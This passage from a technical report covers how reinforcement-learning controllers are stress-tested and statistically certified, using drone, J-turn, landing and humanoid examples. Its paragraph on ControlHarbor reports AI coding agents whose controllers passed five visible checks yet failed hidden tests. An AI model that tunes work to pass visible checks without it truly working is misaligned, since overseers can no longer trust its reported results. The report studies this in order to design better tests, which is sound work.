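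In *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI*, Raz, Ezra and Williams (2021) tested a controller for the emergency descent of a simulated high-speed vehicle. The vehicle starts at an altitude of 30 km and a speed of 3 km/s, and has to reach level flight at 3 km as quickly as possible. Training took 500,000 episodes with varied starting conditions. When they tested the controller beyond the training range, it succeeded every time only if the starting altitude varied by no more than 5%, or about 1.5 km. They measured each success rate over 50 runs, so even when every run succeeded, the true rate could be as low as about 94%, at 95% confidence.

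The timing of a disturbance also mattered. Moderate impulses in the first 20 seconds of the descent had no effect, but the controller could not recover from an impulse between 25 and 30 seconds. A tester who always applied the impulse at 10 seconds would have missed this weakness. Similarly, a gust may do more harm while the inspection drone is turning around a pier than while it is flying straight.

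### From a degradation curve to a limit

Suppose that the drone's maker has replaced controllers A and B, which failed far too often, with a better one. The allocation formula allowed a failure rate of 1.05% in unfamiliar conditions. The maker simulates 5,000 missions for each gust speed, with one gust per mission, and gets these invented results:

| Gust (m/s) | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
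| Missions failed | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 11% |

In gusts of 15 m/s, the 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.8%, which is within the limit. At 16 m/s, the observed rate is more than twice the limit. The break point is therefore 15 m/s.

The operator then compares the break point with the strongest gust it expects. Suppose the 99.9th percentile gust in its wind records is 14 m/s, meaning that the strongest gust exceeds that speed in only one mission in 1,000. The controller meets the failure limit at 14 m/s with 1 m/s to spare. The operator can also require any future controller to have a break point of at least 14 m/s, plus a margin of the operator's choosing.

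This limit is less arbitrary than a round number because it depends on the weather at the bridges and on the safety target. The percentile matters because crashes in gusts above the break point count toward the target of 1 failure per 1,000 missions. If a drone's break point were exactly 14 m/s and it crashed in every stronger gust, those crashes alone would account for all the failures the target allows. If the break point were 15 m/s and stronger gusts occurred in 0.03% of missions, crashes in those gusts would account for at most 30% of the allowed failures.

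The operator has to check what the percentile refers to. If 14 m/s were the 99.9th percentile of one-second wind readings, a 20-minute mission would contain 1,200 readings and, on average, more than one above 14 m/s. If it is the 99.9th percentile of the strongest gust in each mission, the operator should expect only one mission in 1,000 to exceed it, and so needs years of weather data to estimate it precisely. Even then, a weather station on the riverbank may miss gusts that speed up between the piers.

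### The J-turn grid

In a grid, the tester runs every combination of the chosen values. Unlike a sweep, this can show what happens when a gust arrives while the position signal is poor. However, the number of trials grows quickly, and six conditions with five values each make 15,625 combinations.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues used a grid to test the car controller that had a reported success rate of 90.11%. The controller performs a J-turn, a stunt in which the car reverses at speed, spins 180 degrees and drives off forwards. It follows a learned schedule with a fixed command for each of five phases and rules for switching between them. The two most important rules set the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer and the change in heading at which it starts to counter-steer. The developers had tuned the schedule on dry asphalt from a single starting state.

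The grid consisted of:

- four kinds of weather: clear, cloudy, fog and rain
- four waiting times, from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds, between placing the car in the simulator and starting the manoeuvre
- four reverse speeds for the first switch: 6, 10, 14 and 18 m/s
- three changes in heading for the second switch: 75, 90 and 105 degrees
- day and night
- three lengths of time for which the simulation continued after the manoeuvre.

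These make 1,152 combinations, and the researchers ran each one once. They counted a manoeuvre as complete if the car turned through 180 degrees, give or take 10, while the controller was active. They accepted it only if the car had also settled, meaning that in the last half second it rotated at no more than 20 degrees per second and its direction of travel stayed within 15 degrees of its heading.

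The car completed the manoeuvre in 215 trials (18.7%), and the researchers accepted 195 (16.9%). It turned too little in 666 trials and too far in 271. In 299 trials, it turned less than 30 degrees.

The two switching rules interacted. When steering began at 10 m/s, the acceptance rate was between 37.5% and 56.2%, and was higher with a later counter-steer. When steering began at 6 m/s, the manoeuvre worked only with the earliest counter-steer (43.8%). A tester who started at 6 m/s and varied one rule at a time would have concluded that late counter-steering always fails. Six of the twelve combinations of speed and heading had no accepted trials.

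The choice of success criterion also affected the results. The simulation software had a built-in score that allowed an error of 25 degrees and kept measuring after the controller had handed back control. No trial at 18 m/s with 105 degrees completed the manoeuvre, which made that combination one of the six worst, but the built-in score rated it the best, at 54.2% success. The car typically stopped turning at 158 degrees and coasted the rest of the way after the controller had finished. The built-in score also rejected 115 trials that the researchers accepted, 73 of them only because of collision warnings that the software raised while resetting the scene.

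### What the 16.9% estimates

The 16.9% is the share of accepted grid points, and it depends on which values the researchers put on the grid. Without the reverse speed of 18 m/s, at which almost nothing worked, it would have been about 22%. The results therefore don't show that the controller fails in 83% of J-turns. To estimate a failure rate, the researchers would have to weight each condition by how often it occurs on the road.

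The grid also varied the switching rules, which are part of the learned schedule. That is a reasonable way to test how much a mistimed switch matters, but it means the fall from 90.11% overstates the effect of weather and starting state alone. In the best combination of speed and heading, 54 of 96 trials (56%) were acceptable. All trials with the shortest wait failed, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension after the simulator placed it on the road. Excluding those trials raises the acceptable share to 54 of 72 (75%), which is much closer to 90.11% but still well below it.

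The 1,152 trials also provide less information than 1,152 different tests would. Time of day and the length of the simulation after the manoeuvre made almost no difference, as the researchers intended when they included both as checks on the test itself. The other four conditions make only 192 different combinations.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The foggy trials had the lowest acceptance rate of any weather (4.9%), but the car was already rolling when the manoeuvre began, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of fog from that of initial speed. They tested a single vehicle, without obstacles, other traffic or sensing errors, and their list of possible failures omits steering and motor faults. They call for more real trials, especially in the conditions where the simulated car failed.

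They also tried to reduce the number of trials the grid needed with a search that tests the extreme values first, then narrows down the boundary between success and failure. When they replayed the search on the recorded results, it used 631 trials and found 181 of the 195 accepted ones. It found none of the successes with steering from 14 or 18 m/s, where only a few scattered trials had worked. A search for failures can miss rare ones in the same way.

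### Searching for the most likely failure

A tester who mainly wants to find failures can use a search algorithm. Some algorithms look for the worst violation, for example by minimising the robustness value ρ. *Adaptive Stress Testing*, by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), describes a search for the most likely failure instead. The paper argues that testers can find some failure in almost any system, because another car can always swerve into the path of a self-driving car at the last moment. A failure that needs only ordinary disturbances is more useful to know about.

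*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the procedure as a loop. Applied to the inspection drone, it would work like this:

1. The search algorithm chooses the wind for the next moment.
2. The simulator applies that wind, lets the controller react, and calculates how likely the wind was and whether the drone has hit the bridge.
3. The algorithm receives a reward that is higher for likely winds and for a collision.
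4. After many simulated missions, reinforcement learning has steered the algorithm towards the most ordinary sequence of gusts that still causes a crash.

A stress test might find that a drone's controller fails after two moderate gusts if the second arrives just as the drone corrects for the first. A sweep with one gust per mission would never include this sequence.

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found near mid-air collisions in 18. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the system's advice. They also searched 100 encounters between three aircraft and found near mid-air collisions in 25. Some of these occurred because all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same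 instruction. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

The 18% is the share of encounters in which the search found a collision. It does not estimate the failure rate, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a near collision, and the algorithm then steered the aircraft towards each other over thousands of attempts. In the other 82 encounters, they could not tell whether a collision was impossible or the search had missed one. Searches can miss failures. In tests of Zhang and colleagues' lunar lander, a simple search found no violation, but a better one did.

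A search for likely failures also needs realistic probabilities for the events that cause them. Some of the collisions required pilots to make sudden, aggressive manoeuvres. Lee and colleagues considered such manoeuvres even rarer than in their model, because it left out the early traffic alerts that make real pilots more careful. A drone maker whose wind model made strong gusts too common would spend its time on failures that hardly ever happen.

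In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report two further problems. The method tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided, and it keeps finding the same types of crash. They added knowledge about driving to the search and found a wider range of failures. The bridge operator learns little more from ten examples of the same crash than from one, and a crash that no controller could prevent is a reason to restrict flights rather than to reject the controller.

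### Estimating the rate of rare failures

Random testing gives an unbiased failure rate, but it can miss rare failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. It fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes, more than the researchers had used to train it.

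They found the falls much faster by using earlier versions of the controller, which fell more often. They trained a second network on the training records of these versions to predict which starting poses lead to a fall. They then drew many poses at random, tested the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. This took a median of 33 episodes. For a simulated car, it took 5 episodes instead of about 1,000.

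Finding a fall after 33 episodes does not mean that the humanoid falls once in 33. To get the true rate, the researchers used importance sampling. The tester deliberately runs dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use, and gives each trial a weight:

w = probability of the condition in use ÷ probability of the condition in the test.

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed trials, divided by the number of all trials.

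Suppose strong gusts occur in 1% of the drone's missions, but the tester includes them in half of 1,000 test missions. Each test mission with a strong gust has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others has a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. If 40 missions with strong gusts fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000 = 0.08%, although 4% of the test missions failed.

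With importance sampling, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. The method also helped them choose between 50 versions of the controller. Random testing could not rank 36 of them because it had found no failures in any of the 36, while importance sampling led to a version that was more than three times as reliable.

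Importance sampling is weakest when the controller fails in conditions that the tester considered safe. In the drone example, one failed ordinary mission would have added 1.98 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.2 percentage points, to the estimate and more than tripled it. If the tester runs too few ordinary missions to see such a failure, the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues could check their estimate against 20 million random episodes of the humanoid, but a maker who uses importance sampling to avoid running so many trials does not have that check.

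Later work on rare events has tried to deal with this problem:

- *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with three separate regions of failure. One existing method overlooked the third region and gave a biased failure probability. Sampling more widely helped to find it.
- *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a cheap approximation of an expensive simulator to decide where to sample.
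- *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance sampling with exploration and derives a guarantee for the estimated failure probability that holds for a finite number of samples.
- *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) keeps the ordinary mix of conditions and uses a learned classifier only to reduce the random error. The estimate stays unbiased even if the classifier is poor.

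None of these methods can correct a wrong exposure weight. If strong gusts actually occurred in 2% of missions, the drone's failure rate in the example would be 0.16%, no matter how carefully the tester had sampled.

### When the simulator is wrong

All the results so far come from simulators, and a controller may fail earlier, later or differently on real hardware. Chandra Shekar and colleagues checked their simulator with two J-turns in a real Mini Cooper in an empty car park. For safety, they reversed at only about 6 m/s, a speed at which the simulation predicted that the manoeuvre could succeed. The car turned through 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, both within the tolerance of 10 degrees. But two successes in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%, and neither attempt was made under the conditions in which the simulated car failed.

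The simulated forces did not match those on the real car. In the accepted simulated trials, peak sideways acceleration averaged 17.0 m/s², compared with 1.6 and 4.9 m/s² in the real car. The simulated car was also moving faster, but it leaned only about a tenth as much. A car that corners harder should lean more, so the researchers suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. Engineers could perhaps use this simulator to set a limit on the change in heading, but not a limit meant to prevent rollover.

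They also report that the peak angle between heading and direction of travel matched, at 87.6 degrees in reality and about 85 in simulation. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the car had no sensor for the angle. They calculated it from the heading by assuming that the car kept moving in nearly the same direction, and under that assumption any car that spins through 180 degrees will reach about 90 degrees.

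Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) made a much larger comparison of simulated and field trials in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*. Their controller steers a small two-thruster boat that collects floating waste. They trained it in one simulator, then tested it on the real boat and in a second simulator with separately written physics. Under each of 14 conditions, the boat had to pass within 15 cm of each of 15 targets, giving 210 simulated trials and 210 matching field trials. A program supplied the target positions in both settings, so differences between camera images could not affect the comparison.

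The most damaging problem was one the researchers had found in the boat itself. Its microcontroller limits how quickly the thrusters can change power, so going from full reverse to full forward takes up to two seconds. A version of the controller trained without this limit swung from side to side. It reached 14 of 15 targets on its first pass in simulation, but 11 in the field. When the researchers also delayed its position signal by a tenth of a second, it reached 10 in simulation and 9 in the field. The version trained with the limit missed no targets with the same delay.

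The simulated trials therefore revealed the right weakness but may have understated it. With only 15 trials per condition, the difference between 14 and 11 could also be due to chance. The second simulator could show the weakness only because the researchers had measured the signals to the motors and added the limit to its model.

When one thruster lost half its power, the boat missed one target in 15 on its first pass in the field, then turned round and reached it. It missed none in simulation. However, the thrusters worked about 60% harder than in normal conditions, and the success rate does not measure this extra effort.

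The drone's maker could check its simulator by flying a real drone in mild gusts and comparing its drift with the simulated drift. If the real drone drifts 20% further, the break point of 15 m/s is probably too high. Agreement in mild gusts would be reassuring, but it would not prove that the simulator is right at 15 m/s, where the motors may reach their limits.

### Perturbations that are easy to code

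Testers may be tempted to choose random noise because it takes one line of code. Batista and colleagues shifted the boat's target by up to 50 pixels in the simulated camera image, and the boat still reached all 15 targets in the field. They describe this noise as ten times what occurs in practice, but they also report detection errors of up to 10 pixels in field trials, which would make it five times.

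Either way, the result is little evidence of the boat's overall robustness. An error of a few pixels matters much less when the target is close, so the boat can correct its course as it approaches. The microcontroller's power limit did far more harm, and nobody could have included it in a test without first knowing it existed.

Testers also often change one physical constant by a round percentage. *ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated walking and hopping robots. The researchers asked AI coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, to design controllers without neural networks. Some tasks required only speed and a reward at least 90% as high as a trained neural network's. The researchers later ran the successful controllers with a 20% heavier torso, 30% less friction, 20% weaker motors or 10% stronger gravity.

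The controllers designed for speed usually fell under the four changes. The one with the highest reward on a two-legged walker succeeded in every normal run but failed every run under each change. An older, slower controller, with 69% of the neural network's reward, succeeded in all of those runs. On a humanoid, all three fast controllers from the main set of sessions failed every time with weaker motors. The neural networks had similar problems, and the one for the hopping robot fell in every run under two of the four changes.

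When the task required both speed and robustness, two of nine sessions produced a humanoid controller that succeeded in at least 94% of runs under every change, including a push. This suggests that a stress test is most useful if the operator includes it in the specification before design begins. The result does not show that the controllers were robust in general. In a separate task with a stronger push of 100 newtons, all nine sessions failed, although a neural network trained with pushes, noise and delays succeeded in 95% of runs. Wei and colleagues also caution that they ran only three sessions per model and task, all in simulation and with models from one company.

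A better way to choose perturbations is to start from possible accidents. Chandra Shekar and colleagues first identified how a J-turn could go wrong, then which wrong command would cause it, and then which conditions would make that command more likely. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, from a project funded by the US Army, by asking whether a command could be missing, wrong for the situation, too early or late, or stopped too soon. If the inspection drone's controller might command braking too late near a pier, the tester would delay the position signal and add a gust from behind. This test is more informative than adding noise to every sensor.

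### Retraining on the test

Senczyszyn and colleagues demonstrated their process on a drone that has to keep a minimum distance from obstacles. The drone succeeded in 100% of trials in normal conditions, 90% with a new type of obstacle and 55% in heavy wind. After they added wind to the training, its success rate in heavy wind rose to 95%.

This is a good reason to run stress tests early. But as with the robot arm policy trained on moved cameras, the higher figure no longer measures how the controller copes with an unfamiliar disturbance. The published slides don't give the number of trials or the wind speeds, so it is unclear how precise the figures are and whether the test used the same winds as the training.

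A controller can learn to handle its known failures and still have others. Uesato and colleagues replayed the starting poses that had made their humanoids fall during training. One of the five humanoids they tested no longer fell from any of those poses but still fell from others, so a tester who tried only the old poses would have wrongly declared it safe.

Designers can also overfit to a test without training on it. In *ControlHarbor*, the agents could check their controllers on five visible starting conditions, while the final test used 40 hidden ones. In 42 of the 115 sessions that failed, the controller had met the required 90% success rate in its last visible check, which meant succeeding on all five conditions. Five successes in five trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, so the agents had very weak evidence that their controllers worked.

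The bridge operator should therefore keep some stress tests secret from the maker, and these should use different bridges, gust shapes and combinations of faults. It also has to limit how many times the maker can try again. A controller with a true success rate of 90% has a 2.4% chance of achieving the required 96 successes in 100 missions. If the maker submitted 20 such controllers, each tested on a fresh set of 100 missions, the chance that at least one passed would be 38%.

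## Statistical theory: what tests and proofs can show about a limit

A bad controller can pass a test by luck, and a maker who submits enough bad controllers will eventually get one accepted. The operator can use statistical theory to calculate how likely this is and how many trials would make it unlikely. The operator can also use the theory to work out which limits a test can check, but not to decide what the limit should be.

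### Why a good observed rate is not a pass

The ISO/IEC (2025) draft standard on the robustness of neural networks requires testers to set the threshold before the test, which stops them from fitting it to the results. But a network counts as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold, and the draft doesn't require a confidence bound or a minimum number of trials.

Suppose the operator accepted the inspection drone if its failure rate in a test did not exceed the 1.05% limit for unfamiliar conditions. In a test of 200 missions, the drone could fail twice and still pass. A controller that truly fails in 2% of missions, almost twice the limit, would pass 24% of such tests. If the maker flew only 50 missions, its chance of passing would rise to 36%, so makers would benefit from testing less.

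The operator should compare the limit with the confidence bound instead. For k failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves

Σ from i = 0 to k of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05.

The left side is the probability of k or fewer failures if the true failure rate is p. For two failures in 200 missions, the bound is 3.1%, about three times the drone's limit.

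If no trial fails, the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and the bound is roughly 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) compares ten successful landings out of ten with 200 out of 200. Both give an observed success rate of 100%, but at 95% confidence, ten successes show only that the true rate is at least about 74%, while 200 show that it is at least about 98.5%.

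For the drone's limit of 1.05%, the maker needs 284 missions without a failure. If it plans a test that allows one failure, it needs 450 missions, and if it plans one that allows two, it needs 598.

A controller that passes a test at 95% confidence can have much less than a 95% chance of meeting the limit. Suppose that nine out of ten controllers submitted to the operator fail slightly more often than the limit allows, and the tenth fails in 0.1% of missions. Each of the nine has a 5% chance of completing 284 missions without a failure, and the tenth has a 75% chance. About 37% of the controllers that pass would then exceed the limit.

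### Which trials count as independent

The binomial bound assumes that every trial is a separate draw from the conditions the limit covers. If the maker flew all 284 missions at one unfamiliar bridge, the result would show only how well the drone flies at that bridge. If the maker flew them at ten bridges, and the controller either always succeeded or always failed at each bridge, the test would contain only ten independent results. The maker could claim a success rate of 74%, not 98.95%.

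Most cases lie between these extremes. Survey statisticians roughly correct for grouped data by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials in each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. With ten missions at each of 28 bridges and a correlation of 0.1, the 280 missions provide about as much information as 147 independent ones. If none of them failed, the bound on the failure rate would be about 2%. The maker cannot estimate r from a test without failures, so it has to take r from earlier tests or assume a cautious value.

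The simplest solution is to fly one mission at each of 284 randomly chosen bridges, with the weather drawn separately each time. An operator with only 60 bridges on its list cannot do this. It could generate more bridges in a simulator, but the bound would then apply to the simulated bridges. Or it could test the drone repeatedly at all 60 bridges and forbid flights anywhere else.

### False acceptance and false rejection

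A false acceptance is the approval of a controller that does not meet the limit. A false rejection is the refusal of one that does. The three test plans for the drone have the same risk of false acceptance, but they differ in how they treat good controllers:

| Failures allowed | Missions | Chance of passing at a true failure rate of 1.05% | At 0.5% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 284 | 5% | 24% | 75% |
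| 1 | 450 | 5% | 34% | 92% |
| 2 | 598 | 5% | 42% | 98% |

The shortest test has about a three-in-four chance of rejecting a controller that fails at less than half the permitted rate. A maker that expects its controller to fail in 0.5% of missions should plan a much longer test or improve the controller first.

False acceptance mainly harms the people under the bridge. False rejection costs the maker and the operator money, and it can also keep less reliable human pilots flying. The usual 5% significance level limits only the risk of false acceptance, so the operator should also decide how good a controller has to be before rejecting it would be a serious mistake, and make the test long enough that such a controller would probably pass.

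### Testing many metrics at once

The operator may set limits on collisions, drift, recovery time and several other metrics. Suppose there are ten limits, each tested separately at 95% confidence, and the results are independent.

Requiring the controller to pass all ten tests does not increase the risk of false acceptance, because a controller that misses any one limit still has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. But a good controller with a 90% chance of passing each test has only a 35% chance of passing them all.

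If passing one test is enough, the risk of false acceptance grows quickly with the number of tests. A controller just outside all ten limits has a 40% chance of passing at least one test, and a maker could report only that result. The risk is the same if the operator approves the drone separately for ten kinds of bridge and the controller is slightly too unreliable for all of them. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% risk of false acceptance by the number of tests, so each kind of bridge would require 502 missions without a failure instead of 284.

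### Deciding during the test

Testers often want to stop as soon as the results look clear, but doing so changes the error rates. Suppose the maker plans 284 missions, but extends the test to 450 if one fails and to 598 if a second fails. A controller exactly at the limit then has a 9% chance of passing, not 5%, because it gets three opportunities to pass.

Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that allows a decision after every trial. For the drone, the operator could compare a bad failure rate of 1.05% with a good one of 0.1%, and track how much more likely the results are under the bad rate than under the good one. Each success multiplies this ratio by about 0.99, and each failure multiplies it by 10.5. The operator accepts the controller when the ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects it when the ratio reaches 19, which keeps both error rates near 5%. The drone would pass after 309 missions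 without a failure, or after 556 with one. The operator would reject it if its second failure came within the first 186 missions.

Jiang and Yang use a Bayesian version of this idea for controllers that land a simplified, simulated aircraft. A touchdown is safe only if the position error is at most 0.20, the vertical speed is at most 0.15, the pitch angle is at most 0.10, the horizontal speed is within 0.15 of the target, and the contact signal from each of the two landing legs is at least 0.5. They give no derivation for these tolerances, and they chose the required success rate of 95% as a representative value.

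Before the test, they treat every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After each landing, they calculate q, the probability that the true success rate is at least 95% given the results so far. After n landings without a failure, q = 1 − 0.95ⁿ⁺¹. From the 30th landing on, they approve the controller if q is at least 0.95, reject it if q is at most 0.05, and otherwise continue testing, up to 100 landings.

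Jiang and Yang trained controllers with two common reinforcement learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). They froze the PPO controller after every million training steps up to ten million, and the SAC controller after one and two million. These are six of the twelve results:

| Controller | Observed success | q | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 1 million steps | 41.3% | 0.0000 | reject after 30 landings |
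| PPO, 7 million | 94.1% | 0.2415 | none after 100 |
| PPO, 8 million | 87.2% | 0.0005 | reject after 30 |
| PPO, 10 million | 95.7% | 0.5729 | none after 100 |
| SAC, 1 million | 88.0% | 0.0016 | reject after 30 |
| SAC, 2 million | 99.0% | 0.9645 | approve after 74 |

The PPO controller trained for ten million steps would have passed on its observed rate, but the chance that it met the requirement was 57%. The results also show that further training can make a controller worse, so a maker has to test the exact version it will install.

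The approval after 74 landings does not fit the stated rule. The value of q would have reached 0.95 after 58 landings with no failures, or after 92 with one. The reported q of 0.9645 is the value for 99 successes in 100 landings, which would also justify approval, but only after 100 landings.

Jiang and Yang leave it to future work to check how often their rule approves bad controllers. A controller with a success rate just under 95% has about an 8% chance of approval under the stated rule, because it can pass at either 58 landings or 92. A maker that started with a more optimistic assumption, equivalent to 19 successes before the first landing, could get approval after 39 landings instead of 58.

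The approval threshold of 0.95 also needs to be justified. If a is the loss from a false acceptance and r is the loss from a false rejection, approval has the lower expected loss when q is greater than a ÷ (a + r). A threshold of 0.95 therefore fits a case in which a false acceptance is 19 times as bad as a false rejection. If a wrongly approved drone could kill someone, the operator might consider a false acceptance 1,000 times as bad, and the threshold would be about 0.999.

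### Failures too rare to test for

A maker can test the drone against a limit of 1.05%. Testing it against the drone's overall target of 1 failure per 1,000 missions would take 2,995 missions without a failure. Testing an aircraft against aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing therefore cannot establish such low failure rates for software. They also rejected the idea of running several independently written programs side by side and multiplying their failure rates. The programs may fail on the same inputs, and showing that they do not would take just as much testing.

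Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. If assessors start with no particular knowledge of a system, and it runs for some period without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure. After 284 missions without a failure, the drone would have about a 50% chance of completing the next 285 without one. Assessors who claim a much higher chance must rely on what they believed before the test.

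In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the calculation to driverless cars. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Waymo's comparison from 2025 covered about a fifth of the 275 million miles. A change to the software can also make the miles driven before it less useful as evidence.

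These arguments rule out testing as the only evidence. One reply, conservative Bayesian inference, combines tests with other evidence while assuming as little as possible about it. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and colleagues developed the approach. Assessors state only how confident they are, before the test, that the failure rate is at most some low value ε. If this confidence is θ, the method assumes the least favourable case that fits it, in which the failure rate is either exactly ε or just above the limit p. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

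θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the drone's development record makes the operator 80% confident that the failure rate in unfamiliar conditions is at most 0.1%. To become 95% confident that the rate is at most 1.05%, the operator then needs 164 missions without a failure, compared with 284 without this prior evidence. If the operator starts out only 50% confident, it needs 309, so the prior evidence doesn't reduce the number of missions. The method is useful only if the operator can justify the 80% figure.

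Another approach is accelerated testing, which applies importance sampling in a simulator. In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues reported that they could evaluate driverless cars 1,000 to 100,000 times faster this way. The result is still no more accurate than the simulator and the exposure weights.

### What guarantees add to tests

Researchers have also developed guarantees that go further than counting failures in a sample. Each guarantee holds only under its own assumptions:

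| Method | What it can establish | Main assumption | Controllers in the examples below |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes bound | average success in new environments | training and new environments are independent draws from one distribution | from a steering rule with 10 adjustable numbers to three trained layers on top of a fixed image network |
| PAC-Bayes bound under shift | average success after the distribution changes | a known limit on the size of the change | a simple steering rule |
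| Risk verification | safety margin in most runs | independent runs and, for a different system, a known limit on how far its trajectories differ | two layers of 32 to 128 units |
| Formal verification | safety or stability for all starting states in a region | a correct model of the physics and of any disturbances | two layers of 32 units |

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The binomial bound needs environments that played no part in training. A PAC-Bayes bound uses the training environments themselves, and adds a penalty for how much the controller may have adapted to them. Before training, the designer chooses a probability distribution over possible policies. Training replaces it with a new distribution, from which the robot draws the policy it will use. If the average failure rate in N training environments is ĉ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average failure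 rate in new environments is at most

ĉ + √[(KL + ln(2√N ÷ δ)) ÷ 2N].

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution from where it started.

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied a tighter version of this bound to a simulated vehicle that steers around obstacles, with 50 versions of a simple steering rule to choose from. The guaranteed success rate was 82.2% with 100 training environments, 87.9% with 1,000 and 90.4% with 10,000. The true rate with 100 was about 91.3%. Testing on 1,000 fresh environments would have supported a guarantee of about 89% with a binomial bound, slightly more than PAC-Bayes gave with 1,000 training environments. PAC-Bayes is therefore most attractive when environments are too scarce to reserve some for testing.

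More flexible controllers tend to get weaker guarantees. When Majumdar and colleagues let training adjust ten numbers freely, again with 100 environments, the true success rate rose to 92.5% but the guaranteed rate fell to 77.6%. For a robot arm whose neural network chose how to grasp objects, the guaranteed success rate was 70.6%, and the rate on 1,000 new objects was 82.0%.

They also trained a steering policy for a small drone in 1,000 simulated environments, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. The flights are consistent with the guarantee but add little to it, since 18 successes in 20 support only a success rate of at least about 72% at 95% confidence. The drone had no obstacle sensor. A computer calculated the sensor readings from motion-tracking data, so the flights did not test real sensing errors.

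These bounds are harder to apply in reinforcement learning. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the basic inequality assumes bounded losses and independent data, and that typical training violates both assumptions. The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) likewise treats how the data were generated as central to any meaningful guarantee.

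In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) derived a bound that allows for dependence between successive steps of a run. Its penalty grows with the square root of the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps the system takes to forget its starting state. They have to estimate this time from the data, and they deliberately use high estimates because an estimate of a quarter of the true value would halve the penalty. In four simulated running and hopping tasks, the guaranteed reward rose as training progressed. But the guarantee covers the average reward in new runs of the same task, so the bridge operator could not use it to learn how often the drone fails at a bridge it has never seen.

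### Guarantees when conditions change

Majumdar and colleagues extended their bound to environments from a different distribution whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the training distribution is at most a known value B. They trained the simulated vehicle mostly among small obstacles and tested it among larger ones, with B = 0.0819. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3%, and the true rate was about 91.8%. With no allowance for the change, the guaranteed success rate for a policy trained on the same distribution was 93.0% in the original conditions.

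The allowance matters much more when failures have to be rare. If the drone failed in 1.05% of the environments in its test, a shift of the same size could raise its failure rate to as much as 7.3%. Even with B = 0.01, the rate could reach 2.8%. These are worst cases, in which exactly the conditions where the drone fails become more common. The operator also has to know B, and can hardly measure how far real bridges and weather differ from a simulator's without collecting many real examples.

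Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, bound a safety margin instead of a failure rate. For each run, they calculate the robustness value ρ, which is positive if the run met the requirement. They then estimate the margin that a chosen share of runs will achieve. For a share β, N independent runs and a permitted error δ, they use the observed margin at the stricter share

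β + √[ln(π²N² ÷ 3δ) ÷ 2N].

With β = 90%, N = 50,000 and δ = 5%, the stricter share is 91.6%. With fewer than about 890 runs, it would exceed 100% and the formula would give no bound. A test whose length is fixed in advance would need only 29 runs, with the smallest margin among them as the bound. The formula needs more runs, but it remains valid if testers check the results after every run and stop when they like.

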